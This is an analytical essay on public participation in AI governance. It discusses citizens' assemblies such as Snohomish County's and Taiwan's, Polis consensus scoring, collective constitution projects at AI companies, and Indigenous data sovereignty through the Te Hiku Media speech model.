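Whoever has authority over a decision about AI, whether a Finnish regulator or an American county council, still has to find out what the people affected would accept. The cheapest way is a poll. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls of American adults, in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently, which may explain much of the gap. The polls are good evidence that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but a county council could not use them to decide whether its emergency call centre may use AI. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise writes that polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals.

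In public deliberation, people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their verdict. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, often called a civic assembly in the US, whose members are chosen by lot. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, recommended such assemblies for AI. They pointed to a long tradition of public policymaking that includes New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. Most of those are open to anyone who turns up, so they are precedents for participation more than for selection by lot.

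### Fixing a question the assembly can decide

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks by how well they suit an assembly. An assembly is well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is badly placed to diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. It is also too slow to choose an emergency response, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do. Of the four powers, the public would have most influence over defining harm and deciding what follows, while specialists would produce most of the evidence.

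The sponsor also has to be able to act on the answer. Snohomish County, Washington, which has about 870,000 residents, met this condition when it held a civic assembly in spring 2026. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), members considered how the county's own government should use AI, if at all. Reporters had found that employees of two Washington cities, Bellingham and Everett, the latter in Snohomish County, were using ChatGPT for tasks such as answering residents' emails and drafting policy. The county could decide when its staff should use Microsoft's Copilot, even though it could not control how Microsoft trained it.

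However, a narrow question gives the sponsor a lot of control over what people may complain about. Jessica Rhodes, a member who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, said they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. But the county controls building on its land, and less than three weeks after the assembly's final vote, the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly does not seem to have caused the pause, but the timing suggests that Rhodes had raised something the council could decide.

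Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. It would have been better to reserve a session for issues the members chose and to have the council answer those too. Companies tend to ask even narrower questions. In the exercises described below, Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to release it or how quickly to build the next one.

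### Choosing the participants

The simplest method is an open call, which invites everyone. In HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), Youngblood says that public meetings attract "professional citizens", angry people and people with a personal interest, while working families and young adults stay away. An open call is therefore a poor way to estimate public opinion, but it can be good for discovering harms that nobody in the capital knew about. The midwife in the earlier example would have a reason to answer an open call about medical chatbots, whereas a national lottery would almost certainly miss her.

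A recruiter using quotas accepts volunteers, often from a commercial survey panel, until the group has the right mix of ages, incomes and regions. This is fast and cheap, but people who join survey panels may differ from everyone else in ways that no quota covers.

Sortition reduces this problem by starting from a random list. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that in Snohomish County, Civic Genius used voter and tax records to mail 15,000 letters, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. It then selected a group of 40 respondents that resembled the county in age, gender, race and geography. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 finished.

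People still choose whether to reply, and those who already care about AI are more likely to give up three weekends. Matching the group to the census on age and race does not correct for that. Civic Genius provided payment and childcare, which make it easier for people with less time or money to come. It paid $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, well below Washington's minimum wage.

A random sample of 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the assembly would make a bad poll. The organisers partly compensated by requiring 80% support for a recommendation, which in a group of 29 means 24 votes. If 65% of residents would support a proposal after going through the same process, the chance that at least 24 of 29 random residents would vote for it is about 3%, so the threshold filters out most proposals with only moderate support. It also filters out many popular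 proposals, since one that 80% of residents would support has only about a 46% chance of passing.

These calculations assume that members decide independently. After three weekends together they don't, and one persuasive speaker may move several votes. In such a small group, a few votes can determine whether a proposal passes. KNKX reports that 79% backed a proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments. That is 23 of 29 votes, one short of passing.

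A lottery also selects people as individuals. The county includes three federally recognised Native American tribes, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. A group that makes up 2% of the population can expect about half a seat out of 29. Organisers can reserve seats for such a group, which would help its members be heard but would not give the community control of its own data and knowledge.

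Taiwan assembled a larger group by meeting online. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages about AI and the integrity of online information to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. Scammers were using AI to make adverts in which well-known people appeared to recommend investments. From the volunteers, the ministry chose a group of 447 that resembled the population. They met for a day in video rooms of about ten, on a platform from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of under 5 points, but a single day leaves time for only a few fairly well-defined proposals, whereas Snohomish's members started without any.

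### Informing people and letting them talk

Choosing an assembly's speakers can influence the result as much as choosing its members. In Snohomish the speakers included academics in law and computing, a city councillor who also works for Dell, a former prime minister of Norway and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a procurement company. Barrett and Greene wrote their favourable account of the assembly in partnership with Civic Marketplace. National Civic League adds that FIDE North America, an outside body, would both advise on the assembly's design and evaluate the assembly, so it would partly be evaluating its own advice.

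No county employees spoke to the assembly because the county executive kept them away to protect its independence. Several members wanted to question the people they were writing rules for, and Nate Nehring, a councilman who sponsored the assembly, had recommended sending IT staff. The executive's worry was reasonable, since staff might defend the systems they already use. But members who never hear from those staff may write rules that are impossible to follow. Letting members call and question their own witnesses would deal with both problems.

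Members received a list of the AI tools the county already had, including cameras that read licence plates and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were surprised by how many there were, and one asked why the group was there at all. The assembly could recommend withdrawing a tool, but the county had already bought it and trained people to use it, which made such a recommendation more expensive to accept. An assembly has more influence for the same effort if it meets before the purchase.

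On the second weekend, members acted out scenes. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an AI phone operator that didn't recognize how serious it was. Exercises like this can help people imagine how a policy would affect them, but the person who writes the scene decides whether the AI fails. Another group might have acted out a scene in which the AI instantly translates for a caller who speaks no English.

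Some members changed their views. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, told KNKX that he had begun to consider social effects he hadn't thought about before. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to see uses for AI such as translation. These two accounts are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the whole group. Organisers could get better evidence by asking every member the same questions before and after, and by asking them of a similar group of residents who did not attend.

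Skilled facilitators can manage a few dozen people but not a few million. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on a language model that acts as a mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system then:

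- drafted many possible statements for the group,
- predicted how each member would rank them,
- combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to select a draft,
- revised the draft after members had criticised it.

The experiments involved more than 5,700 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers got similar results in a virtual assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population.

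A 56% preference is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. More importantly, the members of a group never spoke to each other, so they could not ask someone to explain a reason, and the system did not check whether their claims were true. The system seems good at finding wording that people can accept, which would be useful near the end of an assembly. But an organiser who skipped the final vote and relied on the predicted rankings would be substituting software's predictions for the votes of people who had never seen the text. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens in this way in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

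### Combining judgements with Polis

Polis is an online tool for finding points of agreement in a large group. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but they cannot reply to each other, which removes most of the opportunity for quarrels. The software then groups people who voted similarly. Taiwan's civic technologists used it in 2015 in a debate about how to regulate Uber.

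To rank the statements, Polis calculates a *group-informed consensus* score by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agrees. With *k* groups and agreement rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose there are two opinion groups, one with 800 people and one with 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 800 | Agree in the group of 200 | Plain vote | Score |
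|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% (720 people) | 20% (40 people) | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% (560 people) | 65% (130 people) | 69% | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.46 |

Statement A wins a plain vote because the larger group likes it so much. Statement B has a much higher score because most people in both groups accept it. The size of a group makes no difference to the score, so 800 people cannot outweigh 200. (In practice Polis adds one to each group's agreements and two to its votes. A group in which one person has voted and agreed then counts as two-thirds in favour instead of unanimous.)

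A statement with 45% agreement in each group scores 0.20, higher than statement A, even though most people in every group don't agree with it. Organisers should therefore require a majority in every group as well as a high score. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, so 80% agreement in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. Fairly comparing conversations with different numbers of groups would require something like the geometric mean, which is 0.8 in both cases.

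An organised group can also use the score to obstruct. If 30 people coordinate their votes and the software treats them as a separate group, a statement that only 5% of them accept falls to a twentieth of its former score. A minority can therefore block a statement it dislikes, but it cannot promote one that matters mainly to itself. If 95% of a small group want a chatbot to respect some local practice and only 30% of the large group agree, perhaps because the rest have never heard of it, the score is 0.29. The method is suitable for deciding what goes into a common requirement, which every group has to live with, but it is a bad way to decide what a community may add for itself.

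Anthropic used the score in 2023 in Collective Constitutional AI, a project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. A survey company recruited about 1,000 Americans to resemble the adult population, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and hateful statements. They turned the remaining statements that scored highly across the two opinion groups into a public constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own.

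Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. It is some evidence, but it comes from one comparison, and a few well-worded principles might have had the same effect whoever wrote them. The public also only stated principles, while Anthropic edited them, trained the models and chose the tests.

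### Whether ordinary people can set technical limits

A common objection to assemblies is that most people know too little to set technical limits. In the Snohomish assembly, for example, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%, while other members preferred 5%.

Part of this disagreement is about values. If an AI system handles 2,000 benefit applications a year, a 15% error rate means 300 mistakes and a 5% rate means 100, and residents are as entitled as engineers to say how many are too many. But no single figure suits every system. An error rate of 15% might be acceptable in drafts of emails that an employee will rewrite, but would be unacceptable in a tool that helps emergency operators recognise heart attacks. In that tool, the kind of error matters as well as the number, because sending an unnecessary ambulance does much less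 harm than failing to send one that is needed.

Members also need to know what an audit of a given size can detect. If auditors find 10 errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, so they cannot tell whether the system is within a 15% limit. If they find 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%, so the system would meet a 15% limit but fail a 5% one.

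A reasonable procedure would have members decide which errors matter and how many of each they would accept. Specialists would turn those judgements into a test and show members examples of systems that would pass or fail, so that members could check whether the test did what they meant. The assembly moved some way towards this. Its recommendations included audits whose frequency depends on a system's risk, and an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, a member, told KNKX that the board should classify each system's risk and work out how to audit it. The members therefore decided that there should be limits but left the numbers to a board that would include residents.

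Lay judgement is harder to use in assessing dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. Members could say how large a risk they would tolerate, but they could not safely read all the test questions, and few could interpret the answers. They would have to rely on testers, so it would make sense to ask them which testers they trust and what those testers must disclose.

### Getting someone to answer

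An assembly without power can easily become a way for a sponsor to look responsive. The simplest protection is for the sponsor to commit, before the assembly meets, to what it will do with the recommendations. Two European assemblies show how much this can matter. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country liberalise its abortion law. Parliament put a constitutional change to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted for it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them. Members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

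The AI exercises had the following effects on laws, policies and models:

| Exercise | What changed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | An experimental model, and later one principle behind a released model |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | Probably the contents of a law on fraud |
| The Habermas Machine, 2024 | Nothing outside the experiment, which had no public decision attached |
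| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | The company's written policy on how its models should behave |
| Snohomish County's assembly, 2026 | No law or policy reported by November |

Taiwan's assembly has the best claim to a large effect. More than 85% of participants supported a set of measures that included making platforms verify who pays for adverts and share liability for victims' losses. In July 2024 the legislature passed a fraud prevention act with both requirements. Tang has since reported that scam adverts impersonating well-known people fell by more than 90%. But Tang ran the process, so an independent count would be more convincing, and scammers may have moved to private messages. The government had been campaigning against fraud since 2022 and might have passed a similar law anyway. The assembly probably at least made it easier to impose duties on large foreign platforms, because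 ministers could show that a cross-section of the public wanted those duties.

Anthropic's project had a small effect on a product. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic did not make the exercise a regular practice. According to Landemore, the public had no input into the new constitution the company published in January 2026, which a small internal team wrote with input from the model and some outside experts.

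OpenAI began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams to build prototypes for public consultation. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI took a simpler approach, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected a few. For example, it decided against allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass persuasion.

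That refusal may well have been right, but it shows that the company decided which of the participants' disagreements counted. The participants also worked alone, without discussion. This is consultation, on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. It still changed the document that governs a widely used product, whereas Snohomish's much more thorough deliberation has not yet changed the county's rules. The difference is probably that OpenAI regularly revises its document and has staff to do so, while a county council has to draft an ordinance, hold hearings and find a majority.

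The Snohomish council agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. HeraldNet, in its editorial, expected the council to explain which ones it would adopt and why. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that assembly members presented their 35 recommendations on 8 July and the council recognised their work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a public discussion on 2 November, lists the recommendations as the outcome and mentions no law based on them. Four or five months is not long for legislation, but the council's commitment would have been stronger with a deadline.

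An assembly has a weak claim to bind its sponsor outright, because twenty-nine unelected people who cannot be voted out would be making law for 870,000 others. Elected councillors can also see conflicts with the budget or other laws that an assembly missed. But a sponsor that may ignore everything will be tempted to pick the recommendations it already wanted. A sensible compromise would be to make the sponsor vote publicly on every recommendation within, say, six months, and publish its reasons for each refusal. If AI companies used the same procedure, they would still control their models, but outsiders could see where they had overruled the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a "Democracy Levels" framework, with milestones that show how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions.

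The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on randomly selected groups and too little on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The Snohomish members exchanged phone numbers and went home, whereas a trade union or patients' association can ask every month what has been done. An assembly's recommendations are more likely to survive if such organisations take them up. But these organisations have their own members and interests, and most people belong to none that deals with AI, which is a reason to have assemblies as well.

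### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A county can act on what its residents want from its own software, but it can do little about spillovers from frontier models that companies build elsewhere. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and national governments.

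The essay appeared shortly after 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI. He promised to give independent evaluators access to his company's systems similar to what employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang think that agreement among executives will not stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects someone else to abandon the stag.

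Suppose each of six developers gains 10 if all of them slow down, 6 if it races whatever the others do, and nothing if it slows down while any other races. A developer should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all five others will is above 60%. If it trusts each of them 90%, independently, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and it will race. At 95%, the chance is about 77%, and it will slow down. So a small gain in trust can change the outcome without anyone being forced. Landemore and Tang argue that building this trust takes verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are brought in by the developers and apply limits the developers set would not reassure a rival government.

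This argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If racing while the others hold back were worth 12, each developer would want to race even if it were sure the others would not. The situation would then be a *prisoner's dilemma*, and better information would not solve it without penalties. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump apparently disagrees, since Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might help change that view or make it politically harder to act on, but it could not reassure a government that wants to win.

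The assembly would also depend on specialists for its facts, since its members could not inspect a model's training themselves. They could still choose among evaluators, set the level of risk that should trigger a slowdown, and report publicly whether they had received the evidence they asked for. Choosing the members would be difficult too. If organisers gave out 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States 4, while Finland would usually get none. The US government might dismiss such an assembly's verdict. Others might doubt whether members from authoritarian countries could speak freely, especially about their own governments' AI programmes.

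The essay followed a broader three-tier plan that Landemore had published in August. Developers would first use their own chatbots, some of which have around a billion users, to ask people what they want AI to do and never do, and would draft a global constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. No court would enforce the result. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and that governments and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint research or chips.

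The first tier is technically possible. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But Claude users are only part of the public, and about a quarter of the world's population is offline. Summarising the answers is also difficult. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people's values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth, and they tended to narrow the range of moral views. If a company's model summarised millions of answers, it might therefore remove the differences that a community most wanted to record.

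Landemore suggests having several models debate and breaking the results down by region to show, for example, where people put privacy first and where they put development first. She accepts that a few companies would still control the models. A stronger check would be to publish the answers, with names removed, so that universities and community groups could write competing summaries. Even then, the companies would influence the questions, and the later tiers would do most to make the process legitimate. If money or attention ran out, the quick draft could become the final one.

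A more modest effort is under way at the United Nations. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On the second day, a group of civil society organisations launched the Citizens' Track on AI. Connected by Data (2026), its interim secretariat, presents the track as a way to carry on the Dialogue's work between meetings. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to connect community assemblies with public deliberation across borders. The track builds on a similar one on climate that campaigners launched at the COP30 summit in 2025. In September the organisers began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies,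 according to the Citizens' Track on AI website.

When communities run the first stage, each can frame its own questions and say in its own terms what counts as harm, which is a clear advantage over a chatbot company's consultation. But the Dialogue cannot adopt a rule that binds a developer or a government. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions. Even a perfect citizens' track would therefore give people influence only over a discussion. The organisers sent the UN recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of July. The most useful thing they could win there is a requirement that the co-chairs answer the assemblies in writing and name, for each proposal, a government or agency with the power to act on it.

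## Keeping a community's authority over its own knowledge

A community can exercise some authority over AI without waiting for the UN or a developer to consult it. It may hold recordings that developers want, and its members may be the only people who can tell a good answer in their language from a bad one. It can use such resources to exercise each of the four powers. It can define what counts as a failure by writing its own tests, produce the evidence by also collecting the data, and judge that evidence by using its own annotators (people who label or grade examples). To decide what follows, it must be able to refuse a system or hold back a release.

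### Consent and licences for data

Consent rules mostly protect individuals, so they work badly for knowledge that many people share. Someone who uploads a family's genealogy also gives away information about cousins who weren't asked. An interviewee in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* calls information about a Māori family or tribe inherently collective because many people hold it at once.

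In 2020, Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues published the CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, explains that they complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A university could follow FAIR fully when publishing a tribe's songs and still violate CARE, because FAIR does not cover who decides whether to publish.

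First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles: ownership, control, access and possession. Possession matters because a community that holds the only copy of a recording can refuse a request for it without going to court. Margaret Yun-Pu Tu notes in Policy Options that health researchers often cite OCAP, but Canada's national AI policy has made only limited use of it.

Principles bind only those who accept them, but a licence can attach conditions to each copy of the data, so that the community can take action against someone who breaks those conditions.

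### From recordings to a released model

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, has documented its work on speech recognition in unusual detail. According to its *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. In 2013, elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work to support the region's own Māori. Staff had been recording native speakers since the 1990s, but transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so they decided to teach computers to do it.

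A speech model learns from recordings paired with correct text. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of these paired recordings in ten days. It holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the data's caretaker, not its owner, uses Māori custom to decide who gets access, and returns any benefit to the source of the data. The Spinoff reports that nobody may use the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Te Hiku decided against an open-source release because most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from one.

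Te Hiku also created its own test, Te Taumata. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports serious faults in the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech benchmark built from translated Wikipedia sentences. It appeared to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. One translation described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, and much of it comes from interviews and community meetings. The part that matters most to Te Hiku features four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up largely without English at home. As the model improved on these elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, so a ministry that relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the model was deteriorating.

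Te Hiku measures progress by the word error rate, which is roughly the number of words the model gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken. Over several versions, the rate fell from 27% to 10%. But *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that staff held back even though its error rate had improved. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes split them, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

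The language specialists refused to accept this fault because the model no longer represented the people it was for. They were willing to accept another new fault, confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences stayed grammatical. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of speech rich in regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further.

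Te Hiku therefore exercised all four powers over this model. It still depended on others for much of what it needed to build it:

- The software came first from Mozilla and later from NVIDIA.
- Te Hiku bought its training computer at a 50% discount, according to the Pulitzer Center, though it keeps the machine in Kaitaia.
- The New Zealand government paid for much of the work. A media release from RNZ, the public broadcaster, puts the main grant at seven years from 2020, so it should run out around 2027.

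None of these suppliers could overrule the specialists about a dialect, but a ministry could end much of the work by not renewing a grant. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another Māori project. The researcher, Keegan, wants three iwi, instead of his university, to be the guardians of a synthetic voice, but a company donated the hosting and computing for only one year.

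Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's sovereignty over it, which also prevents developers from training on the answers. However, outsiders have to trust Te Hiku's results. That may be fine for a transcription tool, but it would be a problem if another country had to rely on those results to approve a dangerous model.

### Whether African AI rules are copies

Effoduh argues that African governments take too much from others when they write rules for AI, a habit he calls normative mimicry. He examines the African Union's 2024 AI strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria, and finds that they carry over foreign models with little adaptation. Colonial rule ranked outside law and knowledge above African traditions, and that ranking persists in the new rules because dependence on outsiders leaves governments less room to choose differently. He proposes basing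 governance on public participation and on African traditions such as Ubuntu, which holds that people become persons through their relations with others.

Yilma and Wodajo (2025) report in *Strategy as Governance* that the African Union's drafters listed the EU's AI Act, a Canadian AI act and a British AI regulation as examples of best practice. But Canada had not enacted its bill, and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. They also find that Ethiopia's draft law largely follows the EU's division of AI systems by risk.

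In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He analysed 99 African Union documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that they consistently reject imported ethics and copied regulation. But most of these documents are non-binding statements or broader digital policies. Officials can sincerely call for African rules and still borrow from the EU's text when they have only a few months to draft. Yilma and Wodajo think this is roughly what happened, since the Union rushed its strategy to have a common position for UN negotiations.

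Ugwumba (2026) instead attributes weak rules to African strategies being organised around "development". He thinks this focus cannot substitute for regulation and lets regulated companies help write their own rules. If he is right, African philosophy will not be enough, because a framework that invokes Ubuntu throughout could still be weak if a cloud provider helped draft it. Nanjala Nyabola, whose work Yilma and Wodajo summarise, also criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu. To answer both critics, Effoduh would need to name practices that an Ubuntu-based law would forbid but the EU's AI Act would allow.

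Copying another country's law can sometimes help. Ethiopia's AI Institute is allowed to develop and sell AI products, help the police with AI-enabled crime and regulate private developers. This gives it a conflict of interest, because it competes with companies it supervises, and a more conventional separation of these roles would probably serve Ethiopians better. Which part of a law a country copies matters more than whether it copies. A country that copies a duty to test medical chatbots can still choose the languages and the graders, but one that copies a list of harms and treats it as complete gives up much of its power to define harm.

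### Leverage and authority

Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* instead identifies African governments' bargaining power and the reach of their enforcement as the main constraint. Singh (2025), in *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, divides this difficulty into two problems. *Scale without leverage* means most governments cannot match the computing and engineering behind commercial models, so they buy access on the vendor's terms. *Voice without authority* means local institutions can state their priorities, but those priorities remain advice unless they shape the contract, tests and updates.

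Singh illustrates both with a health assistant that rural clinics use every day. One morning it refuses to answer questions it answered the day before, because engineers far away have updated the model. The contract lets the vendor do this without consulting anyone.

The ministry's leverage over the vendor depends partly on how cheaply it can leave. Suppose the assistant is worth 10 a year to the ministry, a local alternative is worth 7, and switching has a one-time cost of 6. Over three years, staying is worth 30 and leaving is worth 15 (3 × 7 − 6). The vendor can therefore make the service worse or more expensive by up to 5 a year before the ministry would gain by leaving. If the ministry keeps its records in a portable format and tests the alternative in advance, it might cut the switching cost to 1.5. That would lower the vendor's limit to 3.5 a year, even if the ministry never leaves.

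A community has authority over its knowledge only if some decision requires its approval. Te Hiku's specialists had this authority because the model could not be released until they were satisfied. A ministry could write a similar condition into its contract, requiring a panel of nurses and patients to try each update and approve it before the clinics receive it. An exception for urgent safety fixes would be sensible, since a slow panel could otherwise leave a dangerous fault in place.

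Singh recommends that countries build systems where safety and redress are non-negotiable, buy others with enforceable terms, share what no country can build alone, and decline any system they could not later stop using. A right to refuse is only useful if refusing is a realistic option. For example, a clinic with no doctor may accept a bad contract because it has nothing else to offer patients.

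### How far commons governance reaches

Sharing can also take place outside the state. Garrido-Merchán classifies arrangements in which a community jointly governs some resource that AI needs. He distinguishes five such resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and asks how far each arrangement follows Elinor Ostrom's eight principles. He accepts that copying a dataset does not use it up, but argues that the work of curating, hosting and defending it is scarce. His taxonomy has ten recurrent forms:

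| Form | What people share | Reach over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Data trusts, data cooperatives and Indigenous data regimes | Control over their data | They can refuse new material, but developers have other sources |
| Open datasets | Material that anyone may use | Developers can use it and give nothing back |
| Federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data | Training across, for example, several hospitals | Better suited to specialised models |
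| Public computing | Publicly owned supercomputers | Limited by capacity, and officials usually decide who gets time |
| Open-weight collaborations | A model and its documentation | Much smaller models so far |
| Open benchmarks and software | Tests and tools | Can cover any model that testers can reach |
| Energy cooperatives | Electricity | No say over the model |
| Public AI | Ideally all five resources | Mostly an aspiration |

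BLOOM is the best test of whether a commons can build a frontier model. An open collaboration of researchers trained it on a public supercomputer and released it in 2022. It has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 366 billion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/260 of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Te Hiku's model is far smaller, at 120 million parameters. These projects show that communities can govern useful models, but not that they can govern the most capable ones.

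Communities can still influence frontier models from outside. Withholding data is a fairly weak method, since OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS can both transcribe Māori even though Te Hiku does not release its data openly. Testing is more promising, because a few dozen speakers can expose a failure that the developer's staff would miss. A community can also adapt a model whose weights a company has published. Nobody can then change the model overnight, which solves the problem in Singh's story. But the community still has no say in how the company trained the model, and publishing the weights, which can't be undone, may also let someone else remove the model's safeguards.

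Garrido-Merchán finds that these arrangements are weakest on Ostrom's principle of graduated penalties. Many can punish a member who breaks the rules only by excluding them, and exclusion means little to a company that has already copied the data. His ratings are his own judgement, but the point seems right. Te Hiku would have to discover that a foreign developer had used its recordings and then pay for a lawsuit.

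### Who speaks for a community

A licence gives power to whoever signs it for the community. Grohmann (2026), in *Sovereignty*, argues that the debate about digital sovereignty pits states against large technology companies and leaves out everyone else. Companies now sell governments "sovereignty" in the form of local data centres that the companies still own. He contrasts this with Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement, which has its own technology sector and runs a service for hiring its members as builders and cleaners. The movement calls its approach "popular digital sovereignty" and works sometimes with the state and sometimes against it.

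A movement or a tribal station can also overlook some of its own people. According to Te Hiku, 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North. Te Taumata favours the region's dialect, and men dominate its bilingual recordings. Duncan and colleagues also accepted slightly worse results on contemporary and bilingual speech to make progress on the elders' speech, although they expect younger speakers and learners to use the technology most. That choice is defensible because Te Hiku wants learners to hear and adopt the older sound, but a 20-year-old in Auckland might reasonably have chosen differently.

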